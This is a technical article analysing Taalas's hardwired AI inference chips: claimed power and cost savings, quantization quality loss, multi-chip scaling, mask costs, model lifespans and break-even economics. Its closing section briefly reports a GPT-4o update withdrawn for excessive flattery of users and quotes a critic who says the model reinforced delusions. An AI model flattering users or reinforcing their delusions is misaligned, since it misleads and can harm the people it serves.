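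The claim of a tenfold power saving fits neither the B200 nor the Cerebras wafer. A B200 at 1,000 watts draws five times as much as an HC1 card. A Cerebras wafer, which heise online puts at 15 kilowatts, draws 75 times as much as one card or six times as much as a ten-card server. The figure would make sense as a comparison of energy per token with a moderately busy GPU. Against Verma's H100, the saving per token reaches tenfold when the GPU is serving somewhere between 16 and 64 users.

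The claims could still be true. A single chip on an older process, without HBM or advanced packaging, should be much cheaper to make than a B200, and batched GPUs seem to use several times as much energy per token. But Taalas has published neither a bill of materials nor a measured power comparison, so the factors of 20 for cost and ten for power are only the company's estimates.

### What quantization does to the answers

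Bajic concedes that the HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights somewhat reduce the model's quality. The contractor who writes The Weekly Kaitchup, and whose work for Taalas included quantization and evaluation, says that quantization "clearly impacts model quality". Neither gives a benchmark score.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa have published the most direct outside evidence. They measure quality in bits per byte, the average amount of information a model would still need to identify each byte of a text, so lower scores are better. Testers normally calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, but Taalas's service returns only the text.

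To get around this, the researchers had the service continue the openings of public documents, then fed its answers to the 16-bit Llama to see how often the service had chosen a different token than that model would have. They did the same with 35 quantized versions of Llama whose bits per byte they had already measured. This showed how much worse a model usually is when its tokens differ from the original's at a given rate.

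The HC1 needs an estimated 14.6% more bits per byte than the original Llama (95% interval 12.5% to 16.9%). With a context of 4,000 tokens, it needs 0.62 bits per byte instead of 0.54. That would put the HC1's eight-billion-parameter model at about the level of a good model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers who made the estimate are developing a competing chip, and their method assumes that the HC1's errors resemble those of the 35 test versions. Still, the estimate is based on the chip's actual output, and the whole interval is well above zero.

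Studies of ordinary quantized models suggest what this could mean in practice. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, in 13 compressed formats. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The paper also reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The logarithm of perplexity gives the bits per token, so the last column can be compared with the 14.6% estimated for the HC1.

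| Format | Average score | GSM8K | Perplexity | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 69.5 | 77.6 | 7.32 | |
| 6-bit | 69.2 | 78.2 | 7.35 | 0.2% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_S) | 69.2 | 77.3 | 7.62 | 2% |
| 3-bit, large | 68.8 | 74.1 | 7.81 | 3% |
| 3-bit, medium | 68.1 | 73.2 | 7.96 | 4% |
| 3-bit, small | 65.5 | 68.3 | 8.96 | 10% |

The smallest 3-bit format loses more than nine points in mathematics, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong, but less than one point on the common-sense test. The larger 3-bit formats lose much less with only 0.1 to 0.2 more bits per weight, so accuracy clearly depends on how a format allocates its bits as well as how many it has.

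The HC1 does worse than any of these formats by Manohararajah and Thangarasa's estimate. Even the low end of their range, 12.5%, is worse than the smallest format's 10%. If the relationship holds, the chip would lose more than four points on average and more than nine in mathematics. This evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different texts and Kurt didn't test Taalas's format.

The larger loss may come from how the weights are scaled. Kurt's 3-bit formats divide the weights into small groups and store a scale factor for each. The eight permitted values can then be close together in a group of small weights and farther apart in a group with one large weight. Taalas has not said whether its custom format does this. Using fewer scale factors would make the chip simpler but increase its rounding errors.

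The loss of quality also affects the comparison with GPUs. If the HC1 answers about as well as a model with 1.7 billion parameters, an operator could run such a model on a GPU instead. This would hardly help a single user, because the B300 reached only 445 tokens per second with Qwen3-1.7B, though with a long context of 16,000 tokens. It could help a lot in a large batch, because the smaller model needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic per token. In principle, that could reduce the GPU server's 82 millijoules to about 19, close to the HC1's 15. The actual saving would be smaller, because the GPU still has to read Qwen3-1.7B's KV cache, which is nearly as large as Llama's.

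### From three bits to four

Bajic says Taalas used a custom 3-bit format because the industry had no standard for such short numbers when the company began its design. He expects the HC2's standard 4-bit floating-point formats to solve the quality problem.

With evenly spaced values, the extra bit cuts the average squared rounding error to about a fifth. Three bits give eight levels, and therefore seven steps across the range of the weights, while four bits give 15 steps. Each step is less than half as wide, and the average squared error grows with the square of the step width. Floating-point values also lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

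In Kurt's tests, the best 4-bit format averages only 0.3 points below the 16-bit model, and its mathematics score is almost unchanged. The formats Kurt tested use evenly spaced integers with scale factors, not floating-point numbers, so they are only a rough guide to the HC2. Still, given these results, the contractor's view that better quantization is the easy part seems reasonable.

A standard format would also make testing easier, because someone could run the same 4-bit weights on a GPU and on the HC2. Any difference in the answers would have to come from something other than the rounding of the weights.

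The scale factors may be the harder part for the hardware. In one common standard, MXFP4, 32 weights share a scale that is a power of two, so the chip can apply it by shifting digits. Nvidia's NVFP4 gives each group of 16 weights a more precise scale, which usually loses less accuracy but requires a multiplication for each group. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 14 million of these multiplications per token, compared with the 426,000 shared products that the inferred design computes for the weights. Taalas has not said which of the formats the HC2 supports.

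## Can the design run models too large for one chip?

In principle, several chips can each hold part of a model and run it together. Taalas has planned for this since the HC1's launch but has not shown a multi-chip system in public. Kharya told The Next Platform that one HC1 holds eight billion weights and that a chip of the next generation could hold up to 20 billion. Dividing a model's weights by these capacities gives the minimum number of chips:

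| Model | Weights | HC1 chips | HC2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 120 billion | 15 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model | 671 billion | 84 | 34 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1,000 billion | 125 | 50 |

Autobound also calculates that a trillion weights would take 50 chips. Kharya said that even "trillions of parameters" would take only a few tens of chips. That is about right for one trillion, but two trillion would take 100.

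The figure of 20 billion weights is an ambitious target. At the HC1's 6.6 transistors per weight, the HC2 would need 132 billion transistors, or 162 million per square millimetre on a chip of the same size. Liu and colleagues put the density of a dense 5-nanometre process at 138 million per square millimetre. Taalas would therefore need a more advanced process or fewer transistors per weight. Using fewer transistors per weight is plausible if the memory cell really has only one transistor, because the SRAM and control circuits don't have to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

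### Passing a token from chip to chip

Taalas plans to connect its cards through PCI Express, the ordinary slot connection in a server, and to use pipeline parallelism, in which each chip holds a few consecutive layers. GPT-oss 120B has 36 layers, so six HC2 chips could hold six layers each. The first chip runs a token through layers 1 to 6 and sends the resulting list of numbers to the second chip, which runs layers 7 to 12. The sixth chip picks the next token and sends it back to the first.

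Only that list has to pass between chips. It has 2,880 numbers in GPT-oss 120B and 7,168 in DeepSeek R1, or 5.8 KB and 14.3 KB at 16 bits each. At 12,000 tokens per second, the speed Taalas gives for R1, each link would carry 172 MB per second. A 16-lane PCIe 4.0 connection carries about 32 GB per second, so one user would take up about half a percent of it. With 34 users, enough to keep every chip busy, the traffic would rise to 5.8 GB per second, less than a fifth of the link's capacity.

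Bandwidth is not a problem when a model is split this way. Latency, the delay before a message arrives, is harder to deal with because a token has to cross every link in turn. One commenter on Hacker News expected the links to need both very high bandwidth and low latency.

At 12,000 tokens per second, a token has 83 microseconds to get through all 34 chips. Sending 14.3 kilobytes over each link takes 0.45 microseconds, or about 15 microseconds in total. The delay comes on top. Liu and colleagues give less than 0.1 microseconds for a fast modern link, while a transfer between two ordinary PCI Express cards typically takes around one microsecond to arrive. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, which have to share the rest:

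| | 0.1 µs delay per link | 1 µs delay per link |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the data | 15 µs | 15 µs |
| Delay on 34 links | 3 µs | 34 µs |
| Left for computing | 65 µs | 34 µs |
| Time per layer | 1.1 µs | 0.6 µs |

The HC1 takes about 1.8 microseconds per layer, so the HC2 would have to be 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast. Bajic does promise "even faster execution". The requirement would be looser if the HC2 used the extra module that DeepSeek trained with its model to draft one token ahead. DeepSeek has reported that this yields about 1.8 tokens per pass, so each pass could take 150 microseconds. Even with the slower links, that leaves 1.7 microseconds per layer, close to the HC1's current speed.

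The calculation probably underestimates the delay, because 34 cards would need four of Taalas's ten-card HC1 servers, and a message between servers usually takes longer than one between neighbouring cards. GPT-oss 120B needs only six chips, which fit in one server, and the links between them would take about 7 microseconds per token even with the longer delay.

DeepSeek's layers also don't divide neatly among the chips. Most have about 11.5 billion weights, so an HC1 can't hold one, and an HC2 can hold one but not two. If each chip held only whole layers, the model would need about 60 HC2s. To get down to 34, Taalas would have to split some layers, putting some of a layer's experts on one chip and the rest on the next. The first chip would then send the layer's input and the choice of experts along with its partial result, which would roughly double the size of the message between those chips.

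Splitting a model across chips makes long conversations easier, because each added chip brings more SRAM for the KV cache. DeepSeek R1's compressed cache takes about 70 KB per token across all layers. If each HC2 had 490 MB of SRAM, as the HC1 is roughly estimated to have, 34 chips would have room for more than 200,000 tokens.

### The DeepSeek R1 simulation

When Taalas launched the HC1, it also published figures for DeepSeek R1 of about 12,000 tokens per second for each user, at 7.6 cents per million tokens. The Weekly Kaitchup, whose author has worked for the company, describes these as simulated results for a multi-chip configuration. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that Taalas had already achieved these figures with 30 chips. That can't be right, because 30 HC1s hold 240 billion weights, little more than a third of the model, and the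 HC2 did not exist yet.

The chip count is uncertain. The Next Platform guesses around 35 cards. Each would then hold 19 billion weights, which fits the HC2's stated capacity. With 30 chips, each would need to hold more than 22 billion. Perhaps Taalas assumed a slightly denser chip or stored some weights with fewer bits. Neither The Weekly Kaitchup nor Wccftech gives the weight precision, prompt length or link delay, and the link delay could determine whether 12,000 tokens per second is realistic.

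We can estimate from the price how many users the simulated machine served. A machine that generates 12,000 tokens per second all year produces 378 billion tokens, which at 7.6 cents per million comes to about $29,000, or roughly $820 for each of the 35 cards. Taalas's cost estimate for the HC1 works out at about $4,000 per card per year with one user at a time. If an HC2 card costs the same to run, the two estimates agree only when about five users share the DeepSeek machine. That is possible because a pipeline of 35 chips can work on 35 users' tokens at once.

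By the summer of 2026, heavily batched GPUs had reached similar prices, but Taalas's simulated machine would be more than 200 times faster for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* gives ten cents per million tokens when each user gets 50 tokens per second. For Nvidia's GB200, a rack of 72 GPUs, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives 8.2 cents at 54 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis puts the newer GB300 rack at 5.2 cents with about 690 requests at once and 66.7 cents with 23.

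These prices may not be based on the same tokens, though. SemiAnalysis divides the cost by all tokens, in a test with eight prompt tokens for each answer token. Dividing by answer tokens alone would raise the B200's price from ten cents to 90. Taalas measured the HC1 with prompts and answers of equal length, and it is unclear whether the 7.6 cents covers both. So the simulated system could be anywhere from slightly cheaper than a B200 to many times cheaper.

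GPU operators lose total output when they serve each user faster. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Ultra high interactivity on Nvidia*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200. If Taalas can build what it simulated, its advantage will be at these speeds and higher.

### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and most other large open models are mixture-of-experts models. In most of its layers, DeepSeek R1 runs each token through eight of 256 experts, plus one more that always runs. Each token therefore uses about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. On a hardwired chip, the other 94% still take up silicon.

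A reader's comment on the Sentinel blog argues that hardwiring a mixture-of-experts model loses its main benefit, which is that experts can move in and out of memory. Large servers mostly keep all the experts in memory anyway, but the comment is right that hardwiring loses some of the benefit. A GPU benefits greatly from reading only 37 billion weights instead of 671 billion. A hardwired chip doesn't fetch weights, so it only saves power, because the unused experts do no arithmetic.

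A Hacker News commenter pointed out that a dense model uses every stored weight for every token, so it makes sense to put the arithmetic right beside the weights. A chip for a mixture-of-experts model is instead a large block of memory next to a small block of arithmetic, and past some point a designer would do better to use a manufacturing process meant for memory.

By the earlier estimates for the HC1, storing one DeepSeek layer would take 11.5 billion transistors, at one per weight. Only about 580 million of the weights are active for each token. Summing their products in 1.4 microseconds would take some 410,000 adders, or 0.4 billion transistors, if the experts can share adders. Giving each expert its own adders would keep the wires short, but the adders would then take about 8 billion transistors, nearly all of them idle at any moment.

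The usual reply is that mask ROM is dense enough to make the idle weights acceptable. Another Hacker News commenter doubts this, noting that a model with only eight billion parameters already filled the largest chip TSMC can print. The HC2 would be denser. Twenty billion 4-bit weights on a chip the size of the HC1 come to 98 million bits per square millimetre, only about a third of the density of recent DRAM.

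DRAM would therefore be the better place for an expert that hardly anyone uses, but the active weights would again have to move from memory to the processor. At four bits each, 37 billion weights take 18.5 GB, and reading them 12,000 times a second requires 222 TB/s, as much as ten Rubin GPUs provide.

Silicon cost is less of an obstacle than the idle share suggests. If an HC2 cost the same as the $240 to $360 estimated for an HC1, 34 of them would cost $8,200 to $12,200 before packaging. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek R1 takes 336 GB, which just fits in the memory of two B200s. The outside estimates put the cost of producing that pair at about $9,600 to $14,200. A newer process could easily double the cost of the HC2s, but the two systems' costs would still be in the same range.

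So the density argument works for an operator who needs thousands of tokens per second for each user and has enough traffic to keep the machine busy. It doesn't work if 50 tokens per second is enough, because GPUs with DRAM are already about as cheap and can switch to a different model.

A compromise would be to hardwire only the experts. Yao Jinxin, a Chinese industry commentator cited by Jon Peddie Research, suggests putting them on a hardwired chip while a programmable chip handles attention and the KV cache. Jon Peddie Research thinks the principle is sound but expects the eventual split to look different. The approach would suit AMD, which plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

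In DeepSeek R1 the experts hold about 97% of the weights, so the GPU would have little left to store. But each token would have to cross between the two kinds of chip twice in each of 58 layers, or 116 times. With a one-microsecond delay per crossing, the links alone would take about 170 microseconds per token and limit each user to roughly 6,000 tokens per second. The GPU's work on attention would lower this further.

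### A different pair of masks for every chip

Each chip in a multi-chip hardwired system holds different weights and needs its own version of the two custom metal layers, whereas GPUs in a cluster are identical and the operator decides which weights each one loads. At the average price in Liu and colleagues' estimate, two masks cost a little under half a million dollars, so a full set for the 34 chips of DeepSeek R1 would cost about $16 million. A set for the six chips of GPT-oss 120B would cost less than $3 million.

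The masks also force a minimum order. One wafer yields perhaps 28 to 42 usable chips of the HC1's size, all with the same part of the model. The smallest possible run is one wafer for each of the 34 designs. That makes enough chips for 28 or more complete machines, so a customer who wants only one would have to find buyers for the rest.

Repairs also become more awkward. Any spare of the same type can replace a failed GPU, but if chip 17 of 34 fails, the whole model stops until someone installs another chip 17. The operator would therefore have to keep spares of all 34 kinds or a complete second machine.

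### Hardwired neurons

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have published the most detailed design for a hardwired model on several chips. They reject the obvious approach of giving each weight in GPT-oss 120B its own small multiply-and-add circuit, because it would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon and more than 200 full sets of masks, which they price at $6 billion.

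Their solution, called metal embedding, stores a weight in the route of a wire. Each output of a table has a circuit (the "hardwired neuron") with 16 regions, one for each possible value of a 4-bit weight. A wire takes each input to the region that matches its weight. The circuit adds up the inputs in each region, multiplies each sum once by that region's value, and adds the results.

Suppose the inputs 5, 2, 4 and 7 have the weights 3, 1, 3 and 1. The circuit computes

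3 × (5 + 4) + 1 × (2 + 7) = 36

with two multiplications instead of four. In GPT-oss 120B each output depends on up to 2,880 inputs, so 16 multiplications replace 2,880. This reverses the order that outsiders infer for Taalas's chip, which would multiply first and then let each weight select a product.

The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so adding them up mostly means counting ones. The counters are built in slices with 32 inputs each. Ninety full slices would handle 2,880 inputs, but the number of inputs in each region depends on the weights, and each of the 16 regions can leave one slice partly empty. Each neuron therefore has 106 slices, so that any set of weights fits on the same transistors. This lets the 16 chips share most of their masks, which cuts the estimated mask cost from $480 million to $65 million.

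In a test layout of one small table, the circuit was slightly smaller than the SRAM needed just to store the same weights. That is good for a circuit that also multiplies, but a one-transistor ROM cell should be several times smaller. Each of the 16 chips holds about 7.5 billion weights on 827 square millimetres. That is no more than the HC1 holds on an older process, though the weights on the 16 chips have four bits each.

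The group laid out the main circuits for a 5-nanometre process and simulated the full system, but did not build a chip. The simulated system generates 249,960 tokens per second and draws 6.9 kilowatts, or 28 millijoules per token. The array of hardwired weights covers 69% of each chip but uses only a quarter of the power, because only four of the 128 experts in a layer are active at a time. This supports the view that idle experts take up chip area but draw little power.

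The headline speed is the total for 216 users, each of whom gets about 1,160 tokens per second, far below the HC1's 17,000. This is partly because Liu and colleagues spread every layer over all 16 chips instead of using a simple pipeline. The chips have to exchange partial results several times per layer, and the simulated system takes about 24 microseconds for each layer.

The study's comparison with Nvidia's H100 is much too favourable to its own machine. It measured 45 tokens per second on the GPU and concludes that the machine is 5,555 times faster. But GPT-oss 120B uses only about five billion weights per token, or 2.6 GB at four bits, and the H100's memory delivers 3.35 TB/s. The GPU could therefore generate at most around 1,300 tokens per second for one user, and batching would raise the total well beyond that. Even without batching, a GPU running at that limit would cut the machine's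 lead to about 190-fold. The study's cost comparison is flawed for the same reason, because it uses the 45 tokens per second to calculate how many GPUs the machine could replace.

The estimates of one-time costs don't depend on the GPU measurement. They are $184 million for GPT-oss 120B, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same size and structure as R1, and $462 million for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Taalas's costs should be lower if, as the company says, it needs only two custom masks per chip and fits 20 billion weights on each chip.

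### What became of the roadmap?

In his February 2026 launch post, Bajic described plans to release the mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 in spring and a frontier model (one close to the best available) on the HC2 in winter.

Press reports from the same week describe the next step differently. The Next Platform wrote that Taalas would have a 20-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one chip by summer and a frontier model across several cards by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported a 20-billion-parameter Llama for summer, followed by the HC2.

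| Source | Next model | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Bajic, February | Mid-sized reasoning model on HC1, spring | Frontier model on HC2, winter |
| The Next Platform, February | 20-billion-parameter Llama, summer | Frontier model on several cards, end of year |
| SiliconANGLE, February | 20-billion-parameter Llama, summer | HC2 with a frontier model |
| Autobound, August | | HC2 with 20 billion parameters per chip, summer |

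Bajic's version is the most reliable, because he ran the company and because Meta released Llama 3.1 only with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, never with 20 billion. The reporters probably combined the capacity Kharya gave for the next chip with the name of the model on the current one. A commenter on Hacker News guessed that the reasoning model would be GPT-oss 20B, OpenAI's smaller open model. That would explain the number, but Taalas has not confirmed the guess.

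If the mid-sized model had more than eight billion weights, it would also have needed more than one HC1 and would have been the first real test of splitting a hardwired model across chips. The Weekly Kaitchup expected it to show that the approach works with larger and newer models.

In August, after the spring date had passed, Slashdot's *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas* still said that the company's chip ran a smaller version of Llama 3.1 and that chips for larger models were in development. As of early December, neither Taalas nor AMD has publicly shown an HC2 running, but the chip is not yet late by Bajic's schedule, since winter has only just begun.

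## Is it worth making a chip for a model that will be replaced?

When a better model comes out, a GPU owner can load it the same day. The owner of a hardwired chip has to order new chips and wait for them, while competitors already offer the better model. The old chips have no other use. Notebookcheck compares the HC1 to cryptocurrency mining chips, which do one task very efficiently and nothing else.

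Old GPUs keep some of their value. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from the Princeton technology policy centre CITP, describes the industry's view that a GPU can first train new models, then run finished ones, and finally do general scientific computing. The centre's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a GPU's useful life at one to three years, which is still long enough to run several generations of models.

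### How long do models last?

Developers often shut down a model little more than a year after releasing it. These dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Google Cloud:

| Model | Released | Shutdown date | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
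| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |

New versions of a model can arrive only months apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. If Anthropic had sent Fable 5 to Taalas on release day, and Taalas had kept to its two-month schedule, the chips would have run the latest version for about three weeks.

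A model can still be useful after its shutdown date. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, but that reason doesn't apply to hardwired chips, because switching them off frees no capacity for another model. A developer also can't withdraw an open model such as Llama from people who already have the weights.

But customers can still lose interest. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared, and in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, the programmer Willison (2026) guessed from this that Taalas needs a long lead time. About six weeks later, SambaNova removed the model from its cloud, as Coby announced on the company's forum in *March 26* (2026). Groq shut it down for free and developer accounts in August and pointed users to GPT-oss 20B. Both companies kept it available to some business customers.

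### The break-even point

*Chiplet Cloud*, a 2023 proposal for AI supercomputers built from custom chips, sets the break-even point where the savings over existing hardware equal the one-time cost of the new chip.

The most detailed published cost estimate for a hardwired model looks very good at first. Liu and colleagues compare a rack of eight of their simulated machines, all running GPT-oss 120B, with 10,000 H100 GPUs. Over three years, the rack costs $186 million and the GPUs cost $530 million. Changing the weights twice, at $44.3 million each time, raises the rack's cost to only $275 million.

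But the comparison assumes an unrealistically slow H100. If each GPU ran at its memory limit, about 1,540 could match the rack, at a cost of about $82 million. Batching would reduce the number further. So the rack costs more than the GPUs it would replace, because the one-time cost is spread over only eight machines.

Taalas's fixed cost per model should be far lower, since it changes only two metal layers. Neither its prices nor its full costs are public, so the following example, for a model that fits on one HC1, depends on several assumptions:

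| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of a new model | $2 million | Assumption: up to $0.5 million for masks, the rest for engineering and testing |
| One card and its share of a server | $3,000 | Assumption: $240 to $360 for the chip, the rest for packaging, board, server and profit |
| Power, cooling and space | $50 per card per month | Assumption: electricity alone is about $18 |
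| Card output | 17,000 tokens/s | Taalas's figure |
| GPU rental | $4 per B300 per hour | Assumption |
| GPU output | 21,400 tokens/s per B300 | MLPerf result for large batches |

At these rates, a busy GPU produces a million tokens for about 5.2 cents. An HC1 that never stops produces 44.7 billion tokens a month, which would cost $2,320 on rented GPUs. The number of cards an operator needs to break even is

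cards = fixed cost ÷ (GPU bill avoided per card − price of the card − running costs)

Over 12 months, each card costs $3,600 to buy and run and replaces $27,840 of GPU spending. That saves $24,240 per card, so 83 cards are enough to recover the $2 million.

If the cards are half idle, they replace only half as many GPU tokens but cost almost the same. (GPUs can do other work in the meantime, so their cost per token stays at 5.2 cents.) The last two columns below allow for the HC1's loss of quality. They assume that its answers are only as good as those of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which a GPU might run at a quarter of the cost:

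| Useful life | Always busy | Half idle | Always busy, against a smaller model | Half idle, against a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 189 cards | 547 cards | about 11,000 cards | never |
| 12 months | 83 cards | 194 cards | 596 cards | never |
| 24 months | 39 cards | 85 cards | 206 cards | 725 cards |

A chip can be worth making even if it is used for only six months, provided its answers are as good as those of the model it copies. If they are only as good as a much smaller model's, even a year is too short for cards that are half idle. The HC2's 4-bit weights may therefore matter as much to the business case as faster manufacturing.

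Demand is the harder requirement to meet, because few customers need as much output from one small model as 83 busy cards generate. Together, the cards produce 3.7 trillion tokens a month, or about 240 million answers of 500 tokens every day.

If a model doesn't fit an existing base chip, the operator needs even more cards to justify the cost. *Chiplet Cloud* estimates that designing a language-model chip on a 7-nanometre process costs about $35 million, including masks, software tools, servers and labour. At that fixed cost, the operator would need about 1,440 cards kept busy for 12 months. For a large model such as DeepSeek R1, the masks alone would cost an estimated $16 million or so, eight times the whole fixed cost in the earlier example.

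The chip is easier to justify for customers who need very fast answers. If a B200 also rents for $4 an hour and serves one person at 353 tokens per second, it costs about $3.15 per million tokens, 60 times as much as the batched GPU. At that price, two busy cards recover the $2 million within a year, and so do 25 cards that are busy only 5% of the time. But customers have to be willing to pay for the speed, and Taalas hasn't named one who is.

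### Cheaper models and longer lives

A long chip life is worth less than the table suggests, because other models get cheaper. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the cost of competing GPU tokens fell at the same rate, 24 months of output would save about as much as 10 months at today's price. The number of busy cards needed over two years would rise from 39 to 104. A chip that ran forever would save at most 11.5 months of the original GPU bill.

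That is probably too harsh, since Epoch AI's estimate covers the computing power needed for training, and the cost of running a model may fall more slowly. But it shows why a model that still does its job well can stop being worth running on the old chip.

Raffel, an AI researcher, gives the best argument that a model could stay useful for a long time. He compares language models to passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster once supersonic flight proved too expensive for the time it saved. For example, a model that can already give someone a taco recipe doesn't need to get better at research mathematics to do that job. He expects models much smaller than today's best to handle many tasks, and these smaller models would also be the easiest to hardwire.

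Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* argues both sides. It compares a language model's lifespan to a firefly's and warns that chips will always lag behind. But it also predicts that progress will slow, partly because of new laws and a growing wish in the industry to slow down, and says companies have barely begun to exploit the models they already have. The three Fable releases in five months don't support the predicted slowdown, but existing models could still have unused potential even if progress continues.

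### Taalas's replies

Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. This is plausible for the largest models. Raffel mentions leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion, and 1% of that would pay for many sets of masks.

The one percent ratio doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B, the model on the HC1. Meta used about 1.46 million GPU-hours to train it, which would cost $2.9 million at $2 an hour. One percent of that is $29,000, far less than the price of a single custom mask. The developer has already paid for the training and can't recover that money by choosing GPUs or hardwired chips, so the decision should depend on how much the chips save afterwards.

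The Next Platform adds that major releases are getting further apart and that people grow attached to particular models. It suggests customers might order a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. But 300,000 HC1s running nonstop could write more than 100 answers of 500 tokens a day for every person on Earth. Orders that large make sense only if each copy of the model takes many chips or the chips go into devices that are idle most of the time.

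Some users do become attached to a particular model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers complained. By January 2026, however, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). The share among subscribers must have been higher, because free users could no longer select the model. Still, if the model fit on an HC1, nine chips could serve half a million people who each asked for 50 answers of 500 tokens a day.

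Anthropic has also kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company can't do this for every model because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Hardwired chips would lower the running cost of an old model, but someone would still have to pay the fixed cost of making them for a shrinking group of users.

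Business customers are a better reason to expect models to stay in use for a long time, because they have tested their software with one model and have to test it again with the next. Besides the exceptions at Groq and SambaNova, OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep a model after its shutdown date. These customers may be few, but they are willing to sign the contracts that an order for chips requires.

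The last reply, from The Weekly Kaitchup, is that adapters can adjust an old chip to new tasks. XPU.pub suggests that codebooks could also keep a chip useful through the smaller releases between annual models. Because adapters and codebooks leave the wired weights unchanged, they can extend a chip's life on a narrow task but can't keep a general assistant up to date.

One advantage of owning a hardwired chip is that customers who train their own adapters could use them for as long as the chip works, whereas OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the base model. OpenAI is also ending its self-service fine-tuning, with the last new jobs due by January 2027. It gives no reason on its deprecation page, but it would be less likely to do this if it saw strong demand for adapted older models.

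### Jobs that suit a fixed model

XPU.pub concludes that the gains aren't worth the risk of obsolescence for general computing, but may be for embedded and other rarely updated systems. It also argues that a chip used for only one year could pay for itself, because one Taalas chip can replace several GPUs. It can do that when each user needs very fast answers, but an HC1 serving one user at a time produces only about 80% of the total output of a fully batched B300.

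The research firm Futurum is more favourable. In *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), it sees a place for hardwired chips in frozen, high-volume decode work, but doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its present form.

Embedded devices, such as those in cars and household appliances, may keep the same software for years, and their owners don't expect the newest AI model. *AI baked into silicon* recommends the technology for wearables and other always-on devices. The HC1 draws 200 watts, far too much for such devices. A wearable would need a much smaller model on a much smaller chip that runs slowly and uses almost no power between requests, and Taalas hasn't shown such a chip.

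OpenAI introduced its transcription model whisper-1 in 2023 and plans to shut it down in February 2027, after nearly four years. Models that hold spoken conversations are retired sooner. OpenAI's gpt-realtime will have lasted 17 months, and Google scheduled one of its live speech models to shut down after a year. A transcription model is therefore a safer choice for a chip than a voice assistant.

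Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, also last a long time. Google keeps several for about three years. Replacing one is awkward because the operator has to process every stored document again. But an embedding model reads whole passages at once, as in prefill, so a GPU already uses each weight many times per fetch, and a hardwired chip would save less.

**Draft models.** A drafter's bad guess in speculative decoding costs time but doesn't make the answer worse. The HC1's loss of quality matters less here than in a chatbot. If the drafter proposes five tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the large model produces an average of

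(1 − 0.8⁶) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.7 tokens per pass

If a new version of the large model lowers the chance to 60%, the average falls to 2.4. A hardwired drafter would therefore become less useful as the large model is updated, although an adapter might recover some of the loss. Manohararajah and Thangarasa retrain their drafter for each of five large models and simulate speedups of up to 6.6 times for a single user.

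**Filters and other narrow tasks.** Companies also use small models to screen prompts and answers for harmful content. The same researchers report that their four-billion-parameter filter scores within one point of the best open model on a common accuracy measure, and that their planned chips would classify text in a millisecond or less. Sorting emails or extracting names from documents would suit a fixed model better than filtering, because people who try to get around a filter keep changing their methods.

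A chip for the smallest models may not need fixed weights. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's design keeps a 1.7-billion-parameter model in SRAM, would serve 12 users at nearly 20,000 tokens per second each, and lets the operator load new weights. They have only simulated it, on a newer manufacturing process than the HC1's, and they are promoting their own product. But if it works, hardwiring will make most sense for models that are too large to fit in SRAM and that operators can keep using for a year or more.

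A coding assistant is a poor match for a hardwired chip because its users want the best model available and it spends much of its time running tests and waiting for other software. Techzine points out that a half-second wait becomes significant once a model writes thousands of tokens per second. If an assistant writes 500 tokens and then waits half a second for a tool, the step takes 5.5 seconds at 100 tokens per second. The HC1 writes tokens 170 times faster, but the step still takes 0.53 seconds, so it is only about ten times faster overall.

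### Fixing a flaw

Developers sometimes discover after release that a model behaves badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users too much. VentureBeat later quoted a critic who argued that GPT-4o's training had also made it prone to reinforcing delusions, and that users' campaign to keep it was a sign of the problem.

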